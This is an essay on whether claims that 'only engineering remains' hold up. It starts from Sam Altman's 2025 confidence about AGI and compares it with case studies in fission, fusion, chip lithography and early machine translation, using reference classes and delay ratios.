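# How reliable are claims that only engineering separates AI from transformative deployment?

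## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Forecasters often say that the science behind a hard technology is settled and only engineering remains. They have said this about machine translation, nuclear fusion and driverless cars, and they now say it about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. A *just-engineering claim* is a claim that a technology needs no new scientific idea to work at scale, only development effort, money and time. Such a claim is wrong if the technology turns out to need a *missing idea*, a discovery or method that nobody had when the forecaster spoke. Governments and investors commit large sums because of these claims, so it matters how often they come true and how late.

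Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave a clear recent example in *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post. Altman (2025) wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that 2025 might bring the first AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, with little human direction) to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Near the top of the post, Altman also wrote that there was "still so much to understand".

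### Four claims in one

The post makes four claims. The first is that AGI is possible, which Altman gives as the belief on which the founders started OpenAI. The second is that no missing idea stands in the way, since the company knows how to build it. The third is a loose schedule. Altman linked agents to 2025, qualified with "may", and in an interview reported by TIME he guessed that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's term, which runs to January 2029. The fourth is that once agents work, companies will use them widely enough to change output. Strictly, only the second is a just-engineering claim. The others tend to appear with it, and a reader who accepts one easily ends up accepting all four.

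Possibility is the part of the claim least able to fail alone, because a schedule for an impossible machine is worthless too. But the advertised product can be impossible while the other parts of the claim hold for a lesser one. Suppose a firm promises exact weather forecasts six months ahead. The atmosphere is too chaotic for that, however good the computers, but the firm may still finish a decent ten-day forecast on schedule with methods it already has, and the public may check it every morning.

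The claim that only engineering remains can be false even if the product arrives on the promised date and sells widely. Someone may have discovered a necessary idea after the claim was made, in which case the forecaster got the date right by luck.

Projects that need no new discoveries can still overrun their schedules. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team of academics and teachers writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. The work took eight years. Schools then rarely used the curriculum, and finishing sooner might not have changed that.

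Altman has also distinguished building AI from its adoption. TIME reports that in December 2024 he guessed AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less". But adoption can exceed expectations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had to pay some 200 testers to use ChatGPT before its release, and saw the launch mainly as a rehearsal for a stronger model. A little over two years later, ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users, by Altman's count.

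Knowing how to build AGI is also different from having built it. Two weeks after the post, amid rumours that OpenAI already had AGI, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was telling fans to lower their expectations.

### The basic terms

A *demonstration* is a working instance under conditions its builders chose. *Deployment* is routine use by other people, under conditions the builders do not choose. *Transformative deployment* is deployment wide enough to change how a large part of an economy does its work. Refrigeration, for example, became transformative when farms, ships, shops and kitchens all relied on it.

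Some writers on AI set the bar for "transformative" much higher. Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that this grant-making organisation uses the term only for a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and that most people who encounter the definition take it to mean something smaller. It would also be awkward to score claims against this bar, since *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it "far from obvious" what a change of that size would consist of.

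Much of the gap between demonstration and deployment comes from the *long tail*, the many situations that are each rare but together cause most of the remaining failures. A plumber fixes dripping taps every day without trouble, but jobs go wrong in old houses, each with an odd fitting the plumber will never see again. Engineers measure progress on the tail in *nines*, where each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. An alarm clock that fails one morning in ten has one nine, and one that fails one morning in a hundred has two.

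Andrej Karpathy, who led work on self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that each nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, and that a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has reached only the first. This is an engineer's rule of thumb, and Karpathy was not sure whether the Tesla team had got through two nines or three in five years. If it is even roughly right, it explains why good demonstrations mislead. Suppose a product needs five nines (99.999% reliability) and each takes two years. The 90% demonstration appears in year two and the product in year ten. Someone who saw the success rate rise from zero to 90% in two years and assumed it would keep rising at the same rate would expect the last ten points within three months.

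*Integration* is the work of fitting a system to existing data, software, rules, staff and liability arrangements. It can take much longer than buying the system, just as someone can buy a dishwasher in an afternoon and then need a month to get the landlord's permission, move a cupboard and alter the pipes.

In forecasting, a *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to base a forecast on. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Someone planning a new kitchen might use ten neighbours' kitchen projects as the reference class, and if seven of them overran, the base rate of overrunning is 70%. Kahneman's team could have used a reference class too. One member was an expert in curriculum development, and when a colleague asked about similar teams, the expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken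 seven to ten years to finish. The expert saw no reason to think this team was better than the others, but the team ignored the answer and carried on.

Choosing the reference class is the difficult part. Flyvbjerg asks for one broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its cases are comparable, and concedes that this is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. The method can also fail to predict an unprecedented outcome. People who believe AI differs in kind from every earlier technology will raise this objection, and past cases alone cannot resolve it.

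### Where science stops and engineering starts

White's *Engineering a better physicist* describes physics as the attempt to discover new facts about how things behave, and engineering as the reshaping of elements that are mostly already known. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply while a project is still under way.

In the late 1970s IBM set out to build mainframe computers from superconducting switches called Josephson junctions. The company's physicists argued that the junctions used much less power than silicon and could switch in under five billionths of a second, and White does not fault their physics. But IBM could not make the junctions reliably, cooling the machine cost too much, and silicon chips kept getting better. The project may have run short of money and patience, or it may have lacked some way of making junctions that nobody had thought of yet. The two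 situations look much the same to people in the laboratory, because in both too many junctions keep coming out faulty. Usually people can tell them apart only after a later success shows what the solution was.

People also mistake engineering problems for research problems. In September 2026, Brockman told Stratechery that two years earlier OpenAI would have said a useful AI system needed to hold enormously long texts in view at once in order to remember things. He said that letting the system write notes to itself and read them back had gone "unreasonably far". This simple method largely solved what had looked like a research problem.

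Whether AGI needs a new idea or only more engineering is still in dispute. In the spring of 2026, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over, and that they were "going to go to AGI". Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees. He argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a human being, and would learn and reason better than people do after far less reading. If Bach is right about what AGI requires, the missing idea may be a method for learning that efficiently.

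A workable test has to wait until the outcome is known. An idea was missing if people who know the case can name and date a specific discovery or method that came after the claim, and without which more money and time would not have produced the result. If they can point only to years of refinement, the work was engineering. This test slightly favours the forecaster, because every development programme produces small inventions and most of them will not count as missing ideas.

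### Four outcomes and a ratio

With that test in hand, a case can end in one of four ways.

| Outcome | What happened | Which part of the claim failed |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered on time | The builders reached the milestone by the forecast date, with ideas that existed when the forecaster spoke | None |
| Delivered late | The builders reached it after the date, by development alone | The schedule |
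| Delivered only after a missing idea was found | The builders reached it, early or late, but needed a discovery that nobody had at the time of the claim | The claim that nothing was missing |
| Not delivered | The date has passed and nobody has reached the milestone | The schedule, and perhaps more |

"Not delivered" covers IBM's superconducting computer, which the company abandoned, and any project that is still running past its date and may yet succeed. Claims with future dates, such as Altman's guess about AGI and Trump's term, have no outcome yet.

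Lateness also needs a measure, because without one a one-year delay and a forty-year delay would count the same. The *delay ratio* is the time a technology actually took divided by the time forecast. A builder who promises a garage in four months and finishes it in ten has a delay ratio of 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5. Kahneman's curriculum took 96 months against a forecast of 18 to 30, so its ratio is between 3.2 and 5.3. The ratio can also be below 1. Brockman, who worked at the payments company Stripe before OpenAI, recalls that Stripe expected to spend nine months connecting to the credit card networks and did it in one sleepless day, a ratio of about 0.004.

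For an unfinished project, we can calculate only a minimum ratio of actual to promised time. If an engineer promised a machine within ten years and it does not exist thirty years later, the ratio is at least 3 and still growing. Averages that leave out such projects make forecasts look more accurate than they were.

### Which milestone counts as delivery

The builder in the garage example might count from the day the walls stood, and the owner from the day the car was inside. Technology forecasts leave far more room for such disagreement. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the prediction came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions.

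AGI is even harder to define. According to TIME, OpenAI has long defined it as a system that works largely on its own and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". The company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it instead as a system able to earn the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, at that time $100 billion. Musser recounts that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, and said so in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Brockman, interviewed for the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, said "we're into the AGI era now", but left open whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman named no definition or test, and that no generally accepted one exists.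 People can therefore agree on all the facts about these systems and still disagree about whether AGI arrived before Altman's January post, arrived about twenty months after it, or has yet to arrive.

Even with a fixed product, the result of a test depends on which stage of use it measures. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a sequence from inventions to products, then to people choosing to use them, and finally to changes in organisations, laws and norms to support that use. Results at neighbouring stages can differ widely. According to slides by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the World Bank, perhaps 40% of American adults were using generative AI at the time, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A forecast of wide adoption would have passed if tested against the share of adults using it, but failed if tested against the share of working hours.

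It is fairest to judge forecasters by the milestone they named. If they named none, deployment is the sensible default. A demonstration is too weak a test for someone who promised a working technology, while transformative deployment also depends on customers, regulators and rival products.

### The predictions people remember

Popular memory is a poor guide to how well past predictions turned out. In one of the most famous failed predictions, a US patent commissioner supposedly declared that everything that can be invented has been invented. Conversable Economist (2015) describes two versions of the story, one about Henry Ellsworth, the first commissioner, and one about Charles Duell, who held the post from 1898 to 1901. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, reports that many researchers have investigated the story and found no significant evidence for it. Duell made a good forecast in 1902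 that is rarely quoted. He predicted that all earlier advances would look "totally insignificant" beside those of the new century, as Popik reprints in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*.

People probably remember failed predictions more than correct ones because they make better stories. An eminent person says something, and later events make it look foolish. People collect these predictions in joke lists such as *Poor Predictions about Technology*, where the founder of a computer company says in 1977 that there is no reason for anyone to want a computer at home. Correct predictions are less memorable because they soon read like descriptions of ordinary life.

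Most of the arguments Muehlhauser had seen for or against long-range forecasting were purely anecdotal, with supporters listing forecasts that look prescient in hindsight and skeptics listing failed ones. Individual cases can show how a claim that only engineering remains went wrong, or why it held. But estimating the base rate of failure requires collecting forecasts without first looking at how they turned out.

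## 1945 to 2026: reactors, fusion and chipmaking

Reactors, rockets and chipmaking machines are good first cases because their builders usually promised a specific machine by a specific date, so anyone can check whether it ran. Two of the most famous claims proved correct.

### The atomic bomb and the Moon landing

Physicists learned in the winter of 1938–39 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and soon saw that each split might release enough neutrons to split more nuclei. In January 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the American work on chain reactions, drew up a timetable that allowed one year for a working chain reaction and three years for a bomb. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the chain reaction on 2 December 1942, a month early, and the Army exploded a test bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, about six months late. The bomb's delay ratio is about 1.2.

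That ratio understates how close the claim came to failing. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from a reactor gives off many stray neutrons. In the simplest bomb design, a gun fires one piece of metal into another. With plutonium, the stray neutrons would have made the bomb blow itself apart before much of the metal had reacted. The designers had to crush a ball of plutonium with explosives instead, and the explosive lenses that focus the blast evenly inward date from around that year. So the plutonium bomb needed a missing idea, although the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima did not, because it could use the gun design.

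The project could continue despite the surprise because the Army was funding work on uranium and plutonium at the same time, along with three ways of enriching the uranium. Spare capacity also helped with a smaller problem. The first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, lost power within about a day of starting up because xenon produced by fission was absorbing neutrons. DuPont's engineers had built in about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling them with fuel overcame the effect of the xenon.

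Apollo met its deadline. When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a Moon landing before the decade was out, American astronauts had a total of fifteen minutes of spaceflight. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, giving a delay ratio of about 0.95. Most of the work was engineering, though not all of it applied known theory. The huge F-1 engines burned unevenly and sometimes broke apart on the test stand, and nobody could calculate a fix. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to disturb the flame, changed the plate that sprayed in the fuel, and tried again, through about 2,000 full-scale tests.

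The atomic bomb project and Apollo each had a single customer, the US government, which would also use the result. Nobody could dispute whether either had succeeded. Cost mattered much less than usual. The bomb cost about $2 billion. Apollo cost about $25 billion, compared with the $20 billion NASA's administrator had first suggested, which was already well above his staff's estimate. The goal was also a demonstration. NASA chose the crew, the landing site and the launch day, and it did not have to make Moon landings cheap or routine. It landed twelve people on the Moon before the landings ended in 1972.

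These conditions help but do not guarantee success. The US military had a clear goal and ample money when it tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber. After fifteen years and about $1 billion, it still had no aircraft that could carry both a useful reactor and enough shielding for the crew. Kennedy cancelled the programme two months before his Moon speech.

### Rickover's two kinds of reactor

Turning the chain reaction into a useful engine took longer than turning it into a bomb. The Naval Submarine League counts ten years and four months from Fermi's experiment to the start-up of the US Navy's first prototype submarine reactor in the spring of 1953. That June, Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of the work, wrote a memo that clearly and briefly explains what goes wrong with claims that only engineering remains.

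Rickover contrasted an "academic" reactor with a practical one in a list that Isegoria's *The tools of the academic-reactor designer are a piece of paper* (2023) reprints. The academic reactor is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build. It needs very little development, uses mostly off-the-shelf parts and is still in the study phase. The practical reactor is under construction and behind schedule. It is large, heavy, complicated and expensive, and it needs an immense amount of work on items that look trivial, such as corrosion.

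Both reactors rely on the same physics, and they may be the same design at different stages. A design looks simple before anyone builds it because the problems that will complicate it have not yet appeared. An estimate made at that stage leaves those problems out, so it will usually be too low, even when the estimator is honest.

A coolant that designers considered in those years shows how this happens. Walter Zinn, director of the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, used to ask his scientists which organic liquid they would choose to cool a reactor. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory (2024), when his staff later irradiated a promising candidate, a diphenyl, it immediately began to break down. It released small bubbles of hydrogen, which made the chain reaction harder to sustain. The designers' understanding of fission was not wrong, but they could not have estimated the cost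 of fixing this problem before the test.

Rickover had a stake in the argument, since people with paper designs were competing for the same money. His memo also can't be used to predict which designs will succeed, because every practical reactor was once an academic one. Rickover's own reactor succeeded. He had set January 1955 as the date for the submarine *Nautilus* to go to sea, and it sailed that month. The development was engineering throughout, for a customer that knew what it was buying. As Yang recounts in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, the Navy has built at least one small reactor every year since the 1950s, while civilian construction stagnated. Power Magazine's *Hyman Rickover on Nuclear Designs* applies the memo to newer proposals that have attracted hype, including a fusion plant.

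### Fusion and its missing ideas

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so a reactor has to heat them to about 100 million degrees and hold them together long enough for many to collide. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons.

Opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", as quoted by the think tank Gateway House. Bhabha reasoned that no known science ruled it out and that Fermi's first reactor was less than fifteen years old. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported that some scientists there found the forecast highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted it was conservative.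 When reporters at the next conference asked how long the work would now take, the answer was "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems.

Bhabha's reference class for fusion was fission, the obvious choice. Gelman's *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals that proved harder than people expected around 1970* quotes the blogger Mark Palko, who makes the same comparison and notes that engineers took only about a decade to get from the atomic bomb to a submarine reactor. But fission needs no extreme heat. Fermi's reactor was a stack of graphite and uranium at room temperature, whereas nobody in 1955 knew how a plasma at fusion temperatures would behave.

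A mistaken claim in Britain soon exposed this ignorance. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, director of the Harwell laboratory, announced that a doughnut-shaped machine called ZETA was producing neutrons. He told reporters he was 90% certain that they came from thermonuclear fusion, meaning fusion caused by the heat of the plasma. Such fusion should emit neutrons of the same energy in every direction, but the Harwell physicist Basil Rose found that their energy varied with direction. Instabilities in the plasma were accelerating a few nuclei enough to fuse, while the rest stayed too cool. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

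Theorists already knew that a column of plasma tends to kink and pinch itself off. Over the next decade they found many more kinds of instability and turbulence, and most machines leaked heat far faster than their designers had hoped. The first large improvement came from the tokamak, a Soviet doughnut-shaped design with a strong magnetic field running around the ring. Western physicists doubted the Soviet temperature figures until a British team confirmed them with a laser in Moscow in 1969. In 1982 Fritz Wagner, working near Munich, found by accident that a plasma heated strongly enough can form an insulating layer at its edge, which roughly doubles the time it holds its heat. Physicists call this state H-mode.

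Bhabha's forecast therefore belongs among the claims that needed a missing idea. He partly acknowledged this by saying that a method "will be found", which implies that nobody had one yet. Each of today's best-established routes depends on a discovery made after 1955. The design of ITER, the large international tokamak in southern France, relies on H-mode. The strongest private tokamak uses magnets made from a family of superconductors discovered in 1986. Laser fusion required the laser, which dates from 1960. A big enough tokamak might have worked without H-mode, though nobody in 1955 could have said how big it had to be.

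Nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026) notes that no one has yet built a fusion reactor that generates more power than it consumes. Bhabha's twenty-year forecast is now 71 years old, so its delay ratio is at least 3.5 and growing.

### The December 2022 shot

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 lasers at a fuel capsule the size of a peppercorn. In December 2022, a shot produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Q, the ratio of fusion energy to the energy delivered to the fuel, was about 1.5, and no earlier experiment had exceeded 1. The laboratory had planned to reach this point by September 2012, three and a half years after completing the facility, so the delay ratio is about 4. The physicists succeeded by using rounder capsules, better-shaped laser pulses and slightly more laser energy, which count as engineering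 by the test used here.

Q leaves out the electricity used to make the laser light. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, according to the investment newsletter Konvoy, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. Later shots produced 5.2 and 8.6 megajoules, still less than 3% of the electricity used.

Better lasers would close much of the gap, since the facility's designers never meant it to be efficient. But if a future laser turns 15% of its electricity into light and a turbine turns 40% of the fusion heat back into electricity, the plant needs a Q of 1 ÷ (0.15 × 0.40), or about 17, just to run its own laser. The plant would also have to fire that laser several times a second, all day, whereas the present facility fires at most a few times a day.

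### What a fusion plant still needs

Konvoy takes the 2022 shot as proof that the physics is solved and concludes that fusion now "requires engineering" instead of discovery. Its list of what remains is useful but does not entirely support that conclusion.

The first item is the reactor wall. Fusion neutrons carry no charge, so magnets can't confine them, and they strike the reactor's lining with about seven times the energy of fission neutrons. No metal has been shown to survive this for the thirty years a plant should last, and no existing facility can run the test, although Europe is building one in Spain. Konvoy concedes that structural materials are "still partly physics". If no known alloy is good enough, a power plant will require a new idea, and people will learn this only after the test facility has been running for some time.

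The second item is tritium, of which the world has about 20 kilograms, mostly a by-product of Canadian fission reactors. A one-gigawatt fusion plant would burn 55 kilograms a year, so it must make its own. It would do this by surrounding the plasma with a "breeder blanket" containing lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Nobody has done this at scale. Britain's fusion agency is only now looking for a company to develop a breeder blanket, as the first of five lots in a £138 million tender.

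The third is heat. A tokamak's exhaust falls on one component at the bottom of the machine, which has to withstand about the same heat load as a rocket nozzle, but for years instead of minutes. Chemists and engineers understand the processes behind the tritium and exhaust problems well enough to design equipment, so both problems look more like Rickover's trivial items than gaps in science.

### Fusion projects against their own dates

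When seven partners signed the ITER agreement in 2006, CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement* reported that the reactor would start operating in 2016 and cost €5 billion to build. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the date for the first plasma moved to 2019, 2020 and then 2025, and in 2024 the managers replaced it with a plan to start research in 2034. Auditors cited in Feore's (2026) *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* now estimate that Europe's contribution alone will cost €25.8 billion.

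ITER's latest delay is nine years or about four, depending on the milestone. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) explains that the first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test of a machine without some key parts, while the 2034 machine will be more complete. Operation with deuterium and tritium, which is ITER's purpose, moved only from 2035 to 2039. The distinction is fair, though the managers drew it after missing the easier milestone.

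ITER attributes the delay to the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than anyone had envisioned, quality faults that led to repairs, and planning that was "too optimistic". It does not cite a missing idea. Physics World adds cracked cooling pipes and a halt that the French nuclear regulator ordered over radiation shielding. ITER also lacks the single customer that Apollo had, since seven partners supply its parts in kind.

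Construction has gone better since the reset. On 25 and 26 November 2026 the crew lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor vessel into place, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that this puts the project about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule.

Private companies promised to be faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building a smaller tokamak called SPARC with much stronger magnets. It has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the money that has gone into fusion companies, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). The company makes a careful version of the claim that only engineering remains. Writing on its behalf in *Why CFS is confident we’ll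 demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) says outside experts mainly doubted whether anyone could build the magnets. He says the company tackled that problem first, proved a large prototype in 2021 and has since tested thirteen production magnets. SPARC's design aims for a Q above 10, which leaves a wide margin for reaching 1. But Konvoy puts the first plasma in 2027, against an original aim of 2025, and SPARC will not make electricity. A plant called ARC is supposed to do that in the early 2030s.

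Helion Energy, which Sam Altman backs, set the boldest dates. It plans to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma, without a steam turbine. In 2021 it said its Polaris prototype would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, and in 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a full-scale plant by 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had since changed the goal for Polaris to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine can do while consuming far more electricity than it produces. A Helion executive said the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants from the Next Congress* (2026) gives the end of 2030 as the new date for full power.

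| Machine and milestone | Forecast made | Original date | Position in late 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, first operation | 2006 | 2016 | Due 2034 | 2.8 if the new date holds |
| ITER, deuterium and tritium | 2016 | 2035 | Due 2039 | 1.2 if the new date holds |
| SPARC, first operation | About 2018 | 2025 | Due 2027 | 1.3 if the new date holds |
| Polaris, net electricity | 2021 | 2024 | Not announced; goal reworded | At least 1.6 |

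The private firms' ratios are low partly because the firms are young. ITER's ratio was also low in its first years, before its delays accumulated.

Helion is also the only project here whose basic physics is openly disputed. Neuhauser describes two papers from 2026. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculates that a machine like Polaris would probably not make enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and says the company's assumptions are wrong "by orders of magnitude". Karl Lackner, a German physicist, doubts that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, which the design requires. If the critics are right, more money and time will not be enough to make the design work. Helion replies that it recovers energy far more efficiently than older estimates assumed, and does so before the fuel cools. The company publishes less than its rivals, so outsiders have little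 information to check this reply against.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through or off a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. By the late 1990s they were moving to a wavelength of 193 nanometres and wanted to jump from there to 13.5, in the extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Hiroo Kinoshita, a Japanese engineer, had already printed patterns with similar light in the mid-1980s, and the mirrors that EUV needs also existed. In 2001 a group of American laboratories and chip companies unveiled a full-scale prototype, and the industry expected to start production in about 2005. Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC began using EUV in volume in 2018 and 2019. Counting from the prototype, the delay ratio is about 4.5.

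Most of the delay came from a shortage of light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors, and even the best mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections about 2% is left, so the source has to be very bright. In the design that finally worked, a generator drops 50,000 beads of molten tin a second. One laser pulse flattens each bead, and a second pulse turns it into a plasma that glows at the right wavelength. Around 2011 such sources gave some 10 watts of usable light, and economic production needed about 250. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, reached that figure in 2017. Its engineers also had to stop the tin from coating the mirror that collects the light, a practical problem similar to those on Rickover's list.

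The flattening pulse is the best candidate for a missing idea, because it raised the output several times over. But physicists had already fired paired pulses at targets, and the rest was years of refinement, so the delay was an engineering one. ASML survived the delay partly because its customers needed EUV. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company and promised it about €1.4 billion for research. Meanwhile they got finer detail from the older machines by putting water under the lens and printing each layer in several passes. The older method kept improving, as had happened with IBM's superconducting computer, but each extra pass added cost, and EUV eventually became the cheaper way to print the finest layers.

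EUV has since become transformative because advanced phones and the processors that train and run today's AI systems depend on chips printed with it. In the 1990s, though, it was only one of several candidates to replace ordinary light. IBM and others worked for years on printing with X-rays, and other teams tried beams of electrons or ions. Those methods also rested on sound physics and had working demonstrations, but none became a standard way to mass-produce chips.

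## 1954 to the 1990s: machine translation, chess and expert systems

Reactor designers could rely on a tested theory of the atomic nucleus, but the people who first programmed computers to translate, play chess and diagnose disease had no comparable theory of how humans do these things. They had small programs that worked, and many expected larger versions to handle the full tasks.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

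On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards for a computer. The computer printed an English translation every six or seven seconds, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, who ran the languages institute at Georgetown University, had planned the event with IBM to show that machine translation was feasible. The New York Times reported it on the front page.

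In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) reconstructs how the system worked. It had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 Russian stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and a set of numerical codes. The first code determined which rule the computer applied, and the rule specified which code to look for in a neighbouring entry. Depending on whether it found that code, the computer chose the first or second equivalent, and either kept the two words in order or swapped them.

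For example, to translate the Russian word *ugla* ("of an angle"), the computer split it into the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. Following the stem's rule, the computer checked the ending and found the code 222, an instruction to use the second meaning. It then followed the ending's rule and looked back for the code 23. It found none, so it put "of" before the noun and printed "of angle".

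Before anyone wrote the program, the linguists tested the method on officials in Washington who knew no Russian. *Electronic Translation* (Journal of the Franklin Institute, 1954) reports that the officials reached the right translations by following the written instructions, so the rules were mechanical. But the linguists had also chosen the sentences. None of them was negative, asked a question or joined two clauses. Most came from a few patterns about chemistry, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal", with different nouns slotted in. The journalists preferred about twenty sentences on other subjects, and Hutchins concludes that the linguists had written vocabulary entries and codes specially for those.

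Dostert said nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation "may well be an accomplished fact" in important areas of several languages. He also estimated that scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules. That estimate makes his forecast a just-engineering claim, because it implies that the remaining work was to write more rules of the same kind and compile a bigger dictionary.

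Three years later, Dostert (1957), in *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research*, was more modest. He described the field as "barely past the threshold" and admitted that some of the 1954 rules were ad hoc. His group had studied the 1954 codes for a few months and decided not to build on them. He now had more than twenty researchers. Their program for Russian noun and verb endings alone ran to about 500 statements, and their rules for when to insert "the" in English were right about 80% of the time.

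### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, took up machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951, when probably nobody else in the world was working on it even half-time. By the end of the decade he was one of its best-informed critics. In his most famous example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, but any reader knows at once that John's box was in a playpen. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

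Neither a dictionary nor grammar can settle which meaning of "pen" is intended, because the dictionary lists both and both are nouns that fit the same place in the sentence. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had launched the field, had suggested that a computer could settle the meaning by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for an intelligent reader. A program that links "pen" with nearby words about writing will correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand", but it will wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen". Readers choose correctly because they know how big pens, playpens, inkstands and toy boxes are.

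Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could put this knowledge into the machine. He thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia", and that even an encyclopedia would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inference at the right moment.

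Bar-Hillel conceded that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But since nobody could tell in advance where they would turn up, an editor would have to check everything. This is a clear early description of the long tail. He also warned against what an earlier paper had called the "80% fallacy". Suppose the words of a twenty-word Russian sentence allow 30,000 combinations of English meanings, and a program narrows them down until only four words remain uncertain, with three possible meanings each. That leaves 81 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so the program has eliminated more than 99% of the original 30,000. This makes it look almost finished, even though the four remaining words are the hard ones.

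Bar-Hillel was right about the methods of 1960 but wrong about imaginable programs, since today's language models translate the sentence about the pen correctly. In a longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) wrote that only machines able to learn could consistently translate well, which is the kind of solution that eventually worked. But he also warned researchers against overestimating statistics, and machines came to translate well by learning from statistics. Bar-Hillel (1962) later wrote that automatic translation would "never approach that of qualified human translators". He could see that an idea was missing, but he could not tell from this whether someone would find it.

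### What the ALPAC committee found

Bar-Hillel advised giving up on full automation and pairing the machine with a human editor. By 1964 the US Air Force was doing this, and the agencies that funded the research appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to find out whether it was worthwhile. The committee's report (ALPAC, 1966) concluded that it was not. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for work by outside translators. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, for translations that experts thought were better. A document spent an average of 109 days in the machine system, while the cheaper service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

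Reassembling the pages with their figures and equations accounted for 40% of the machine system's costs, and this was an integration problem that research on grammar could not solve. Editing accounted for another 31%. If the program's output had needed no editing, the system would still have cost about $25 per 1,000 words, less than the outside translators at $33 but more than the $16 service. Better linguistics alone therefore could not have made the Air Force's system the cheapest choice.

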